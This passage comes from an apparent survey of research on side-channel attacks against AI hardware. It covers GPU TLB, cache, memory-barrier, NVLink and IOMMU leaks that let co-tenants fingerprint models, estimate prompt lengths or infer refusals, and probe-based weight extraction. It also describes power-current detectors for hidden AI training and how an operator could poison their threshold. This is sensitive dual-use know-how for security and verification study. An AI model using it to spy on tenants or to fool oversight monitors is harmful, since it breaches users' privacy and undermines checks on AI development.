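No MIG instance on the GPUs in the study had more than 40 gigabytes of memory, so once a program has started up, it finds nearly all its address translations in its own instance's TLBs.

This makes the third-level TLB much less useful for spying on an uncooperative victim, who uses it mainly while loading the model and data. In a laboratory test, Zhang and colleagues recorded the first 30 seconds of training and identified which of six software frameworks the victim was using. Their classifier made no errors, even on combinations of network and dataset it had not seen. Learning that a neighbour uses PyTorch instead of TensorFlow is of little use by itself, but some workloads may expose more. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), which treats the shared TLB as a performance problem, reports that programs in different instances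 slow down when they compete for it.

With virtual GPUs, the virtual machines instead take turns, so a spy cannot observe the victim's activity as it happens, but the TLB's contents survive the switch. Jin, Guo and Zhang exploited this with Prime+Probe in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, filling the third-level TLB during one of the spy's turns and checking it at the next. One round takes about 0.1 milliseconds, while the shortest turn they measured lasted about 1 millisecond. GPU programs on these virtual machines also used the same virtual addresses every time they ran, which helps the attacker because the victim's pattern repeats.

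The researchers ran the attack on their own server, with an NVIDIA A10 card divided the way Microsoft Azure divides it for a machine that gets a third of the card. They identified with 91% accuracy which of 100 websites a user was visiting. In the video game Counter-Strike 2, they could tell whether an opponent was hiding in a particular spot. On public clouds, they checked only background noise, scheduling and the features the attack needs.

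Jin and colleagues describe their attacks as the first side-channel attacks across virtual machines on virtualised GPUs. However, as Kim and colleagues describe it, *Leaky DNN* also had the attacker and victim in separate virtual machines on one GPU. Jin and colleagues' attacks are a more serious threat than *Leaky DNN* because they don't need performance counters or an outdated driver. They are only indirectly relevant to MLaaS, because neither target was an AI model. NVIDIA concluded the issue was not a bug, but said its newer GPU designs would isolate the TLB better.

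Some earlier GPU covert channels relied on NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which merges several programs so they can run at the same time. Zhang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a cloud would use MPS, because it does not keep the programs' memory addresses separate and no provider should use it for tenants who distrust one another.

### Memory barriers

MIG divides the GPU's second-level data cache. Gu and colleagues confirmed on an H100 that one instance cannot evict another's data from it, so Prime+Probe on this cache fails across instances. But they found another way for activity in one instance to affect the cache in another.

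A memory barrier makes a program wait until its earlier memory operations have taken effect. On the H100, a barrier in one MIG instance also reaches the cache partitions of the others, where it slows a particular kind of read. Programs rarely request barriers directly, but one occurs whenever a program launches a kernel (a function sent to the GPU for execution). An attacker can therefore time its own reads of this kind to detect when another tenant launches kernels.

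Different language models launch kernels in different patterns, and the team used these patterns to identify the model. The patterns also differ between the prefill and decoding phases. An attacker who knows the model can time each phase to estimate the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer. Kernel launches are more useful than the TLB signal for spying on a language model because they continue for as long as the model is running.

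### Page migration on Grace Hopper

*PAGE404*, the attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, exploits access-counter page migration on NVIDIA's GH200 module, known as Grace Hopper. The module's GPU can read the Arm processor's main memory directly, but its own memory is faster. To decide which data to move there, the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each 2-megabyte region of main memory. When a count reaches a threshold, 256 by default, the hardware notifies the driver, which copies the GPU's most recently read 64-kilobyte page into GPU memory.

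The chip has only 256 of these counters. If programs read from too many regions, new regions take over counters from old ones, and the old counts are lost. The team tested whether MIG prevents this between instances. One program read a page until it was two reads short of the threshold, then paused while a second program read from hundreds of other regions. The first program then made its last two reads. If its page did not move, the second program had taken over its counter. This happened at about the same number of regions whether or not the programs were in separate MIG instances, so the counters are shared across the entire GPU.

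Tenants on the GH200 share a driver because they get MIG instances through containers. Virtual GPUs would give each tenant a separate driver, but NVIDIA does not support them on Arm processors. The shared driver handles each migration in a fixed series of steps, some of which must wait for queues or locks that other work also uses. One tenant's activity can therefore delay another's migration. Nazaraliyev and colleagues caution that virtual GPUs might only shift the delays to the software that manages those GPUs.

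The researchers built a covert channel from each of these shared parts. In the first, the receiver brings a page close to the threshold and waits. The sender displaces the counter to send a one or does nothing to send a zero. The receiver then finishes its reads and checks whether the page has moved. This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5% errors when the programs used two groups of counters. The second channel, which relies on delays in the driver, reached 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but only about half of the runs succeeded.

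The counters are less useful against an ordinary victim, because they record only the GPU's reads from main memory. To test them as a side channel, the team had to modify ten benchmark programs so that their data started in main memory. The team could then tell the programs apart with about 95% accuracy.

Delays in the driver reveal a wider range of activity. A spy measuring them could distinguish 25 sample GPU programs with nearly 94% accuracy, and 25 processor benchmarks with 89% accuracy even though the victim was not using the GPU. The paper attributes the processor result to a lock on a process's memory map, but this explanation seems incomplete because threads of the same process compete for that lock, whereas the spy and the victim run as separate processes.

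The 94% accuracy in identifying language models, mentioned earlier, also came from these delays. For a harder test, the team trained a classifier on a GH200 in CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on recordings from a machine with a different driver version at Lambda, a commercial cloud provider. It was 72% accurate, which is high given the change of machine and the 20 candidate models. But the classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads. A commercial service can load a model once and keep it running for days, so a spy who arrived later would miss the burst.

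Estimates of text length have a similar limitation. In the Gemma 3 1B test, which handled one prompt at a time, the researchers estimated the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer with an average error of 4.6. The spy found the end of the answer by looking for the pattern of delays produced as the victim's program shut down. A server that stays running between requests would not produce that pattern after each answer, and one that handles several requests together would mix their timings. The paper also describes the test data as "stratified by class", which suggests the test runs may have repeated prompts the estimator had already seen. If so, the error could be larger on new prompts, even on the same machine.

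NVIDIA did not consider this coarse leakage a security issue and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that tenants on systems with several GH200 modules could affect one another through the driver even without a shared link.

The researchers have the better argument on NVLink, since the delays they measured arise mainly in the driver. NVIDIA is right to describe the leakage as coarse. The paper itself calls its results mainly "coarse-grained fingerprinting", and the attack did not recover any weights or text. But coarse information can still be sensitive, and a customer who has read that MIG isolates tenants might not expect another tenant to learn which model they are running.

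The attacks below do not need performance counters.

| Attack | How tenants share the GPU | What the attacker learned | Where the tests ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim and colleagues) | Time slicing | Which of 20 image classifiers the victim was training | The team's own computer, not rented hardware |
| *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang and colleagues) | MIG | Data from a cooperating sender; which of six frameworks the victim was using | Covert channel on rented Puzl Cloud hardware; framework test in a laboratory |
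| TLB attack on virtual GPUs (Jin and colleagues) | Virtual machines taking turns | Websites visited; hidden opponents in a video game | The team's own server; supporting checks on rented machines |
| *Behind Bars* (Gu and colleagues) | MIG | Which language model was running; number of tokens in prompts and answers | Main tests on a server with one H100 |
| *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | MIG, with containers sharing a driver | Data from a cooperating sender; which of 20 language models was running; total tokens for one small model | Mostly CloudLab; model identification also on a Lambda cloud machine |

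## What leaks between tenants on separate GPUs in one server?

Even when each tenant has a whole GPU, researchers have measured leakage through the GPUs' connections to one another and through their connections to the server's main memory. These tenants do not share the parts of the chip that attacks on time slicing and MIG rely on.

### Reaching another GPU's cache

NVLink lets a program on one GPU read and write another GPU's memory. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) timed reads of local and remote memory on a DGX-1, an older NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs. They found that the hardware caches the data in the second-level cache of the GPU that owns the memory, not that of the GPU reading it.

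An attacker on one GPU can allocate a buffer in a neighbouring GPU's memory and use it to fill that GPU's cache. This makes Prime+Probe possible across the link, contrary to what two of the researchers predicted in 2018. Working from a separate GPU also helps the attacker, because storing measurements in local memory doesn't disturb the cache being observed.

The team trained a classifier on recordings of cache misses over time, and it identified six programs with 99.91% accuracy. The programs were short samples from NVIDIA's toolkit, such as vector addition and matrix multiplication, and the team ran them on an otherwise idle machine.

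The researchers varied the number of neurons in the single hidden layer (between input and output) of a small neural network. The average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons to 10,197 with 512. The averages for the four sizes tested were far enough apart to distinguish, but the researchers gave no error rate and presented the test as preliminary.

They also reported a covert channel that carried 3.95 megabytes per second with a 1.3% error rate. This speed is hard to reconcile with their timings. The channel used four cache sets in parallel, so each set would have to carry one bit about every 0.13 microseconds, but a single read from the remote cache took at least 630 clock cycles, or about 0.4 microseconds on a P100. The numbers would fit if the speed were in megabits per second, which would make the channel eight times slower.

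The attack works only if the attacker can allocate memory on the victim's GPU. NVIDIA's software returns an error when no NVLink connects the two GPUs. In a cloud that gives each customer a virtual machine with its own GPU, the attacker's programs could not normally address the victim's GPU. The attack better fits a shared research server, where several users log in to the same operating system.

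### Traffic on the links

An attacker can also look for congestion on the link between GPUs. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Bridge*, repeatedly copied 256 bytes between two V100 GPUs and timed each copy. A copy took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was idle and 68,000 when another program was moving 1.25 megabytes across it. A covert channel based on this difference carried 45,500 bits per second with 3.2% errors. Four molecular simulation programs also left visibly different traces, but the team had not yet tested whether a classifier could tell them apart.

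The same group did so in *NVBleed*, using a DGX-1 and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100 GPUs. Their faster covert channel carried about 70,600 bits per second with 4.8% errors. In the side-channel attack, the victim ran one of 18 programs. Eight simulated molecules, and ten trained neural networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. The attacker timed copies over a link that the victim was using. In a second version, the attacker also read performance counters that add up the traffic of every program on the link. The timing results are more relevant to a machine whose driver restricts these counters.

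The table gives the best F1 score that any of the team's classifiers achieved. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| GPUs used by the victim | DGX-1, timing only | DGX-1, timing and counters | Google Cloud, timing only | Google Cloud, timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

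These scores are weak evidence of what leaks between tenants who each have GPUs to themselves. On both machines, an NVLink runs directly from one GPU to another, so a program that sends data over it needs access to the GPUs at both ends. The attacker was therefore copying data between GPUs that the victim was also using. In the tests with eight GPUs, the victim used every GPU in the machine.

One further experiment did separate the tenants. The researchers rented a machine with four V100 GPUs from Google and split it into two virtual machines with two GPUs each. A link connected the two pairs, but neither virtual machine used it. The attacker could not slow the victim's traffic, so timing revealed nothing. But the attacker's traffic counters rose and fell with the victim's activity, even though the victim's data travelled over a different link. From these readings, the team identified which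 of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6%.

This failure of isolation is surprising, and the researchers do not explain how the counts pass between the virtual machines. The team rented the whole machine and set up both virtual machines, so the result is not evidence that one Google customer could spy on another. As in *Leaky DNN*, the attacker may also need to install an older driver to read the counters, which the paper says major clouds allow.

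All of these experiments used the first two generations of NVLink, and *NVBleed* leaves the third generation and NVSwitch for future work. In *NVBleed*, a transfer of only 4 bytes could delay the attacker's copy by more than 10%. A transfer that small cannot fill any link, so some of the delay must arise elsewhere, perhaps in the circuits or software that set up each copy, and a faster link would not necessarily remove it. Nazaraliyev and colleagues argue that congestion attacks are becoming harder because they depend on filling the link, and the link between processor and GPU on the GH200 carries 900 gigabytes per second. Their argument does not account for delays caused by transfers too small to fill a link.

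Nazaraliyev and colleagues also cite *Veiled Pathways*, in which Miao, Zhang and colleagues built channels through GPU memory, GPU-to-GPU links and GPU-to-host links without administrator rights.

### Why main memory leaks

The attack by Song and colleagues requires only that both GPUs use main memory behind the same memory controller, even if the GPUs aren't connected to each other. A shared memory controller is much harder for a provider to avoid than a connection between GPUs.

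When a GPU reads or writes main memory itself, which is called direct memory access (DMA), the IOMMU translates each address. Like the GPU's own address translation, this uses multi-level tables in memory and a small cache of recent translations. When a translation is not in the cache, the IOMMU looks it up in the tables through a page-table walk, which can add several reads of main memory.

Suppose a GPU writes 4 gigabytes per second to main memory. If it keeps overwriting one small region, the IOMMU already has the translations cached, and the memory controller handles little besides the data. If the GPU spreads the same writes over a large region, the IOMMU's cache can't hold all the translations, so the IOMMU has to keep walking the page tables. These walks add reads at the memory controller, which delay another tenant's reads even though the GPU's data rate is the same.

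To measure this delay, the attacker's GPU reads from its own buffer in main memory and times a block of reads with its clock. Each read gives the location of the next, so the reads cannot overlap. The team had the victim write 4 gigabytes per second to either a large or a small region. The large region made each of the attacker's reads about 80 nanoseconds slower, and the team could separate the two cases perfectly in five independent runs. The small region was hard to distinguish from an idle victim. The delay grew with the size of the region until the region reached around 24 mebibytes (about 25 million bytes), which would be 6,144 pages of 4 kibibytes each, and then levelled off.

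The paper's summary says that the signal follows the number of pages rather than the data rate, but both matter. The team's own formula is

signal ≈ *k* × bandwidth × *f*(footprint)

where the footprint is the amount of distinct memory the victim touches, *k* is a constant, and *f* is close to zero for a small footprint and levels off for a large one. With a very small footprint, no data rate they tried produced a signal. At 128 mebibytes, each additional gigabyte per second added 3.8 nanoseconds. An attacker therefore cannot read the footprint directly from the delay. In a test with five footprint sizes, a classifier chose the right one 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

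### Finding the cause

Writes over a large region slowed the attacker's reads by 70 to 79 nanoseconds. To find out where the delay came from, the researchers switched off the IOMMU on their workstation. The slowdown disappeared, then returned when they switched the IOMMU back on, which makes gradual drift in the measurements an unlikely explanation. The two GPUs also had separate IOMMU units, so they were not competing for the same translation cache.

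For the second control, the team used a server with two processors, each with its own memory, and moved the victim to a different memory controller. When the attacker and the victim used the same processor's memory, the victim's activity added 336 nanoseconds to an idle read time of 845 nanoseconds. When the victim used the other processor's memory, its activity added 0.3 nanoseconds. The pattern was the same with the attacker on the second processor. The result suggests keeping tenants on separate controllers as a defence. The team tested this defence and another that pads the victim's footprint.

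The second control is convincing evidence that the contention occurs at the memory controller or in the memory behind it. The evidence that page-table walks cause it is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that switching off the IOMMU also changes other parts of the path to memory, and they could switch it off on only one of their three machines. The signal was also strong only when the victim's GPU wrote to main memory. Reads changed the attacker's timing by at most 3 nanoseconds, whatever the footprint. Reads need address translation too, so page-table walks alone do not explain the difference between reads and writes.

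### What the delay reveals about a language model

The victim models kept some of their data in main memory, a practice called offloading. During generation, one model read about 8 gigabytes of weights per second from main memory but wrote back only about 1 gigabyte per second. The signal comes from writes, so it was small, adding about 6 nanoseconds to a read time of 872 nanoseconds. The attacker could still detect nine of ten requests by taking the median over half-second intervals.

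On the server with two processors, the attacker could estimate the length of answers from the signal. The correlation, given earlier as 0.99 for one model, ranged from about 0.95 to 0.998 across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights when the attacker could separate the requests. But when the task was only to sort answers into short, medium and long, the attack did no better on most models than a coarse measure of the victim's activity.

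The attacker used the same durations to infer whether the model had refused a prompt. The best balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.955 in one run of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 44 prompts. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the attack scored 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs and failed in a third. It did not work reliably on Llama-3.1-8B, even though that model took at least 90 seconds longer to answer a question than to refuse one. The attack failed completely on Mistral-7B, which refused only two of 22 forbidden prompts.

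The attack failed in three of nine fresh runs of the larger models because it could not tell where requests began and ended. The attacker's idle read time can drift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, far more than the few nanoseconds that a real model adds. The detector missed some requests and split others into several. With only nine runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

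Overlapping requests defeated the detector almost entirely. When the victim generated two answers at a time, the detector registered only two periods of activity across 60 requests. The attack also failed on an otherwise idle server because it needs main memory to be busy. An attacker can create that load, but doing so uses resources and a provider could notice it.

### Production serving software

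The production-style system that showed no measurable slowdown combined vLLM, a widely used serving system, with LMCache, which moves vLLM's KV cache to main memory. Detection stayed at chance in all four configurations tested, including one with 48 simultaneous requests in which writes peaked at 8.5 gigabytes per second.

The researchers suggest that the writes were too brief to detect. LMCache sends data in bursts of about 16 milliseconds between computations, so the controller is idle most of the time. In a synthetic test, continuous writes at 50 gigabytes per second were fairly easy to detect, while bursts at the same peak rate were almost undetectable. But the bursts also carried much less data. When they compared steady and bursty traffic with the same average rate, the difference in detectability nearly disappeared, so a low average rate may explain the failure to detect LMCache's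 writes just as well.

They estimate that the victim must write at least 2 gigabytes per second on average for the signal to be detectable. This cannot be a general threshold, because two of their offloaded models leaked while writing less than 1 gigabyte per second. The minimum probably depends on the machine and on how steadily the victim writes.

Another serving system, SGLang, did leak. It kept part of a 14-billion-parameter model in main memory and wrote about 6 gigabytes per second almost continuously. When requests were well spaced, the attacker's length estimates correlated with the true lengths at 0.996. This test and the vLLM test ran on different servers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the software or its traffic.

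Song and colleagues say that this kind of offloading is common in cost-sensitive GPU clusters, but they give no figures. In one of their tests, an SGLang victim with offloaded weights produced about three tokens per second, which is too slow for most commercial chat services, so a provider with enough GPU memory has good reason to avoid offloading. The most exposed customers are probably those who rent a GPU too small for their model and run the model themselves.

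## What do power, electromagnetic and bus signals reveal?

The values of a model's weights affect how much power the chip draws, and researchers have used this to recover weights as well as architectures. None of the timing attacks on shared GPUs and main memory recovered weights, because weight values rarely affect timing.

### Why power draw depends on the data

A chip represents each bit by the voltage on a tiny wire. When a transistor switches to raise that voltage, the chip draws an energy of about

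*E* ≈ *C* × *V*²

where *C* is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it takes to change the voltage) and *V* is the supply voltage. A bit that keeps its value needs almost no energy. Suppose a register, a small store inside the chip, holds 0101. Overwriting it with 0110 changes two bits, while overwriting it with 1010 changes all four and draws more power.

The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that change from one to the other. When data travels along a bus, a set of wires between components, the Hamming weight, which is the number of ones in the data, often predicts the power better. The changing current also creates a magnetic field, so a probe near the chip can pick up much the same information as a meter on the power supply.

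*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) distinguishes two ways of using side-channel recordings. In simple analysis, an attacker looks for visible patterns in one or a few recordings. These can reveal an architecture, because different types of layer draw power in different patterns. In correlation analysis, the attacker compares many recordings with predictions to recover weights.

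### Recovering a single weight

Suppose a chip multiplies a known input *x* by a secret weight *w* and stores the result in a register that previously held zero. The attacker guesses a value for *w*, calculates the result for many inputs and counts the 1 bits in each result. If the guess is right, the counts should rise and fall with the measured power. The table compares two guesses, using invented power readings.

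| Input *x* | 3*x* in binary | Ones if *w* = 3 | 5*x* in binary | Ones if *w* = 5 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000011 | 2 | 000101 | 2 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 000110 | 2 | 001010 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 001001 | 2 | 001111 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 001111 | 4 | 011001 | 3 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 010101 | 3 | 100011 | 3 | 6.8 |

The attacker tries every possible weight and keeps the one with the highest correlation between the counts and the power. For example, the correlation is 0.997 for a weight of 3 and 0.19 for a weight of 5, so the attacker prefers 3.

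If an attacker predicts the signal from the number of ones in a value, guessing 6 for a weight works as well as guessing 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits without changing how many are ones. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a systematic review of physical attacks on neural networks, that such ties make weights harder to recover. Predicting the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ from the register's previous contents, can help break these ties.

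A layer adds up many products, and the chip usually does this in steps:

*s*<sub>*j*</sub> = *s*<sub>*j*−1</sub> + *w*<sub>*j*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>

Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can calculate the first partial sum for every input and use it to attack the second weight. Nine 8-bit weights then take 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, compared with 256⁹ (about 5 × 10²¹) for guessing all nine together.

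The attacker has to know the inputs, the architecture and the order in which the chip adds the products of inputs and weights. Real recordings also contain noise from everything else the chip is doing, so an attack may need millions of measurements.

### Readings available to software

Many processors report their own energy use so that software can manage heat and power. The energy counters in Intel processors update about once a millisecond, so at 3 gigahertz each reading covers about three million clock cycles. The readings can help show where one layer ends and another begins, but they cannot isolate a single multiplication. DeepTheft, an attack that uses these counters, therefore recovers a model's architecture but not its weights.

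*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) cites attacks that recovered model architectures, layer types and layer settings through Intel's power counters and NVIDIA's power-monitoring tools. Linux developers restricted the Intel counters to privileged users in 2020, after researchers used them to extract encryption keys, so an ordinary cloud tenant should not be able to read them for the whole machine. GPU power readings are mainly a concern when tenants share a GPU, because a tenant with a whole GPU would normally see only its own consumption.

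On an FPGA, a co-tenant can build a power sensor. All the circuits on the chip share a power supply, and its voltage dips slightly when a neighbour's circuits draw more current. Lower voltage slows circuits down, so the co-tenant can measure the neighbour's activity by timing a circuit of its own. According to Sanjaya and Mishra, attackers have used such sensors to find the boundaries between layers, the number of neurons and the extent to which an AI accelerator reuses the same circuits within a layer.

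Amazon's cloud rejects FPGA designs that contain the self-oscillating loops that the simplest sensors use, but other sensors work without them. A bigger obstacle for the attacker is that commercial clouds have generally rented each FPGA to one customer at a time.

### Probes on small devices

Much of the work with physical probes builds on a study of two microcontrollers, the simple processors inside appliances and sensors. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) removed the chips' packaging and recorded their electromagnetic emissions while small networks processed known, random inputs. They recovered the number of layers and neurons, each layer's activation function, and the weights. They argued that better antennas would make opening the chip unnecessary, but did not test this.

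*BlackJack* (2023) reproduces the attack to test a defence and reports an accuracy loss below 1% in the recovered networks. The attacker does not need exact weights to achieve this. Horváth and colleagues' review lists the attack as recovering seven bits of each 32-bit weight. Batina and colleagues say they demonstrated all their attacks on both an 8-bit and a 32-bit chip, but a later paper on Google's Edge TPU lists weight recovery on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful.

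The same method can recover a network's input if the attacker already knows the weights. If an input occurs only once, the attacker cannot average over many runs, but a single run uses each input value in many multiplications. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, recovered inputs from one measurement.

Power measurements can also reveal whether an image was in the training data. Networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, and Sanjaya and Mishra found that this difference shows up in the power draw near the end of the computation. On two microcontrollers, their attack scored up to 0.907 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

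Microcontrollers are easy targets because they carry out operations one after another. GPUs run many operations in parallel, but *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from two small NVIDIA GPUs made for devices such as cameras and drones. The researchers removed the heat sinks and held a probe between capacitors in the power-supply circuit beside each chip. They also needed an identical device whose weights they could change, to find out when the signal from each weight appeared.

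| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Compute units on the GPU | 1 | 8 |
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Measurements needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to work out one weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Numbers recovered | 9,564 from two layers | 316 from one layer |

The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights. At six minutes per weight, extracting a million weights would take one computer more than 11 years. An attacker could divide the work among many computers, and the team thought a well-funded company or state could extract the whole model, though they lacked the resources to do it themselves.

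On the Orin Nano, the team could not get past the first layer. The chip multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the results in one step. In the first layer, only one of the four weights mattered, which left 256 possibilities. In later layers, the attacker has to guess all four weights together, from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possibilities. An attacker who can set three of the four inputs to zero needs only 256 guesses for the remaining weight. The team did this on a single-layer network, but it is harder deep inside a network because the attacker controls only the first layer's inputs. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

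In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered architectures, but not weights, from Google's Edge TPU, a low-power AI chip. They removed the fan and heat sink and scanned the chip's surface for the spot with the strongest signal. To identify a layer, they ran all 5,530 possible versions of it on the same device, recorded each one once and chose the version that best matched the victim's recording. They then kept that version and moved on to the next layer. Each layer took about three hours, so their largest network, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

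Across 18 networks, the attack identified 99.91% of the settings correctly on average. That figure covers the layers but not all the connections between them. When two branches of a network joined, the recording showed the join but not always where both branches came from. The team assumed the attacker would guess the missing connections correctly.

In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay recovered the design of LeNet, a very small image classifier, from an accelerator based on an open NVIDIA design. They identified LeNet's settings with more than 95% accuracy even though the accelerator ran several operations in parallel.

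### Traffic between the chip and its memory

An AI chip usually keeps large amounts of data in separate memory chips. Each layer of a neural network writes its results there for the next layer to read, so anyone who can see the memory addresses being used can work out the layers' sizes and connections, even if the data is encrypted. Batina and colleagues credit Hua and colleagues (2018) with the first such reconstructions, of the image classifiers AlexNet and SqueezeNet. Hua's team got the addresses from a hardware trojan, a hidden circuit in an accelerator they had built themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could obtain them.

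The same team recovered some information about weights by exploiting a shortcut called zero pruning, in which the chip saves memory traffic by not storing results of zero. Take a single output *wx* + *b* that the chip stores only if it is greater than a threshold *t*. With *t* = 0 and a positive weight, the attacker raises *x* until a write appears, at

*x*₀ = −*b*/*w*

This gives only the ratio of the two secrets. If the attacker can also change the threshold, the write appears at a new point, *x*₁ = (*t* − *b*)/*w*, and subtracting the two gives

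*w* = *t* / (*x*₁ − *x*₀)

For example, if the write first appears at *x* = 3, and then at *x* = 5 after the attacker raises the threshold to 4, the weight is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Gupta and colleagues point out that this requires control of the threshold, which an ordinary attacker may not have.

Kurian and colleagues list a 2020 attack that combined bus observation with electromagnetic measurements on NVIDIA's K40, an early data-centre GPU. The attack recovered the arrangement of the model's layers but not their detailed settings. The Hermes attack of 2021 recorded PCIe traffic between a CPU and a GPU. A program normally sends the weights over PCIe when it loads a model, so an attacker who can read unencrypted traffic can copy them directly. TEEs can encrypt this traffic, although researchers have broken some TEEs by attaching hardware to the memory bus.

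### How far the results carry over to data-centre GPUs

Horváth and colleagues are sceptical that attacks on a few weights would extend to whole networks. Most of the attacks they reviewed recovered only the first layer, and many recovered a single filter with nine weights. An attacker needs the results of one layer to attack the next, so mistakes accumulate.

The reviewers tested how much errors in the recovered weights matter by adding random errors to the weights of several image classifiers. MobileNet needed a correlation of more than 0.9994 between the true and recovered weights to keep its accuracy above 77.8%, but the best attacks reached about 0.9975. DenseNet-121 needed only about 0.997 to stay above 80%, so the best attacks would already be accurate enough for it if they could maintain the same precision throughout the network. An attacker with some training data could also retrain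 the recovered network to repair the errors, which the simulation did not include.

The size of data-centre GPUs is a more serious obstacle than accumulated errors. A data-centre GPU has more than a hundred compute units, compared with eight on the Orin Nano. If a probe picks up 100 equally active units and only one handles the target weight, the correlation falls to roughly a tenth. The number of measurements needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so it rises about a hundredfold. Horvath and colleagues suggest placing separate probes over different compute units, which would help but make the attack more expensive.

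Large batches, in which a GPU processes many requests together, add more noise. On the Orin Nano, increasing the batch from one image to 16 raised the number of measurements the attack needed only from about 300,000 to 500,000. The team explained that a small GPU can run only a few of the extra operations at once and does the rest later. The result may not hold on a large GPU, which could run many more at once. The attacker also knew every input in the batch, whereas in a commercial service most of the batch would come from other customers.

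Many data-centre models now use weights of 8 bits or fewer, which leaves an attacker fewer values to guess for each weight. But GPUs multiply such numbers in blocks and add many products in one step, so the attacker may have to guess several weights together, as on the Orin Nano. Horváth and colleagues found no physical attack that had extracted a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

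Architectures are easier to recover from a large GPU. Maia, Xiao and colleagues held a $3 magnetic sensor to a GPU's power cable and recovered the detailed structure of networks running on the GPU. According to Kurian and colleagues, the attack was tested on four NVIDIA desktop cards, including the Titan V, and recovered detailed settings only for convolutional layers. Because the sensor did not have to be near the chip, the attack is far easier to carry out than one that uses a probe under the heat sink.

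Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, describe attacks that require physical access as infeasible in data centres. This is reasonable for an ordinary customer, but the operator and its staff have that access. An operator that hosts a model without a TEE can usually copy the weights from memory, so it has little reason to use a probe. Physical measurements are more useful to someone who has physical access to the machine but cannot read its memory.

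### Telling training from inference at GPU scale

An inspector checking an agreement on AI development might use power measurements to look for secret training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, could show that an operator was secretly training a model. A coil around the supply cable recorded about 200,000 samples per second, for 23.4 hours in total. The detector learned only from permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating answers) and flagged anything that looked different.

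The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that the experimenter had disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. In a continuous test, it found all 188 short periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. Only about half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idling, so the false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour.

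An alarm means only that the work does not match the declaration, and the detector also raised an alarm almost constantly when the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. An operator could sabotage the check by running training while the inspector records the permitted work. Adding just 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, without causing any false alarms that might warn the inspector.

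Kimpson cites two other studies from 2026 that trained classifiers to distinguish model training from other work, using examples of both. One used supply current and was 97% accurate on model families that were not in its examples. The other used readings from the GPU's own monitoring software and was 98% accurate across nine types of GPU. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% in the supply-current study, and to 43% in the software study, for a disguised form of training that changes only a small set of added weights. A second test in the supply-current study brought detection back to at least 98%. Kimpson tested neither this disguise nor an operator who adapts to the detector.

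The H200 results are good evidence that supply current reveals the general type of work even on a large GPU. When Kimpson left prompt reading (prefill) out of the permitted examples, the detector flagged all of it, so the current also differs detectably between prefill and decoding. An operator or intruder might use this difference to estimate the lengths of a customer's prompts and answers, at least when the GPU handles one request at a time. The experiment used one GPU and a model with only 168 million weights. Large models run across many GPUs, and a single meter on a server's power supply would measure the combined current of all the server's GPUs.

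## What can a customer learn from response times alone?

Customers of a hosted language model share GPUs, memory and a waiting queue, so one customer's request can change how fast the service answers another's. The co-tenants who estimated answer lengths from a neighbouring GPU had to run a program on the victim's machine, but an ordinary customer doesn't need to, because the provider already puts both customers' requests on the same hardware.

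Most of these channels come from the serving software, which determines whether one customer's intermediate results are reused for another. Reuse saves work and so shortens the response time. Different chips would not prevent this, but a provider can close the channels by changing its software, which usually makes the service slower. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes one exception: a GPU can run faster for a while after idling, so work that the server skips for one customer can speed up later work for others.

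### Why a repeated opening gets a faster answer

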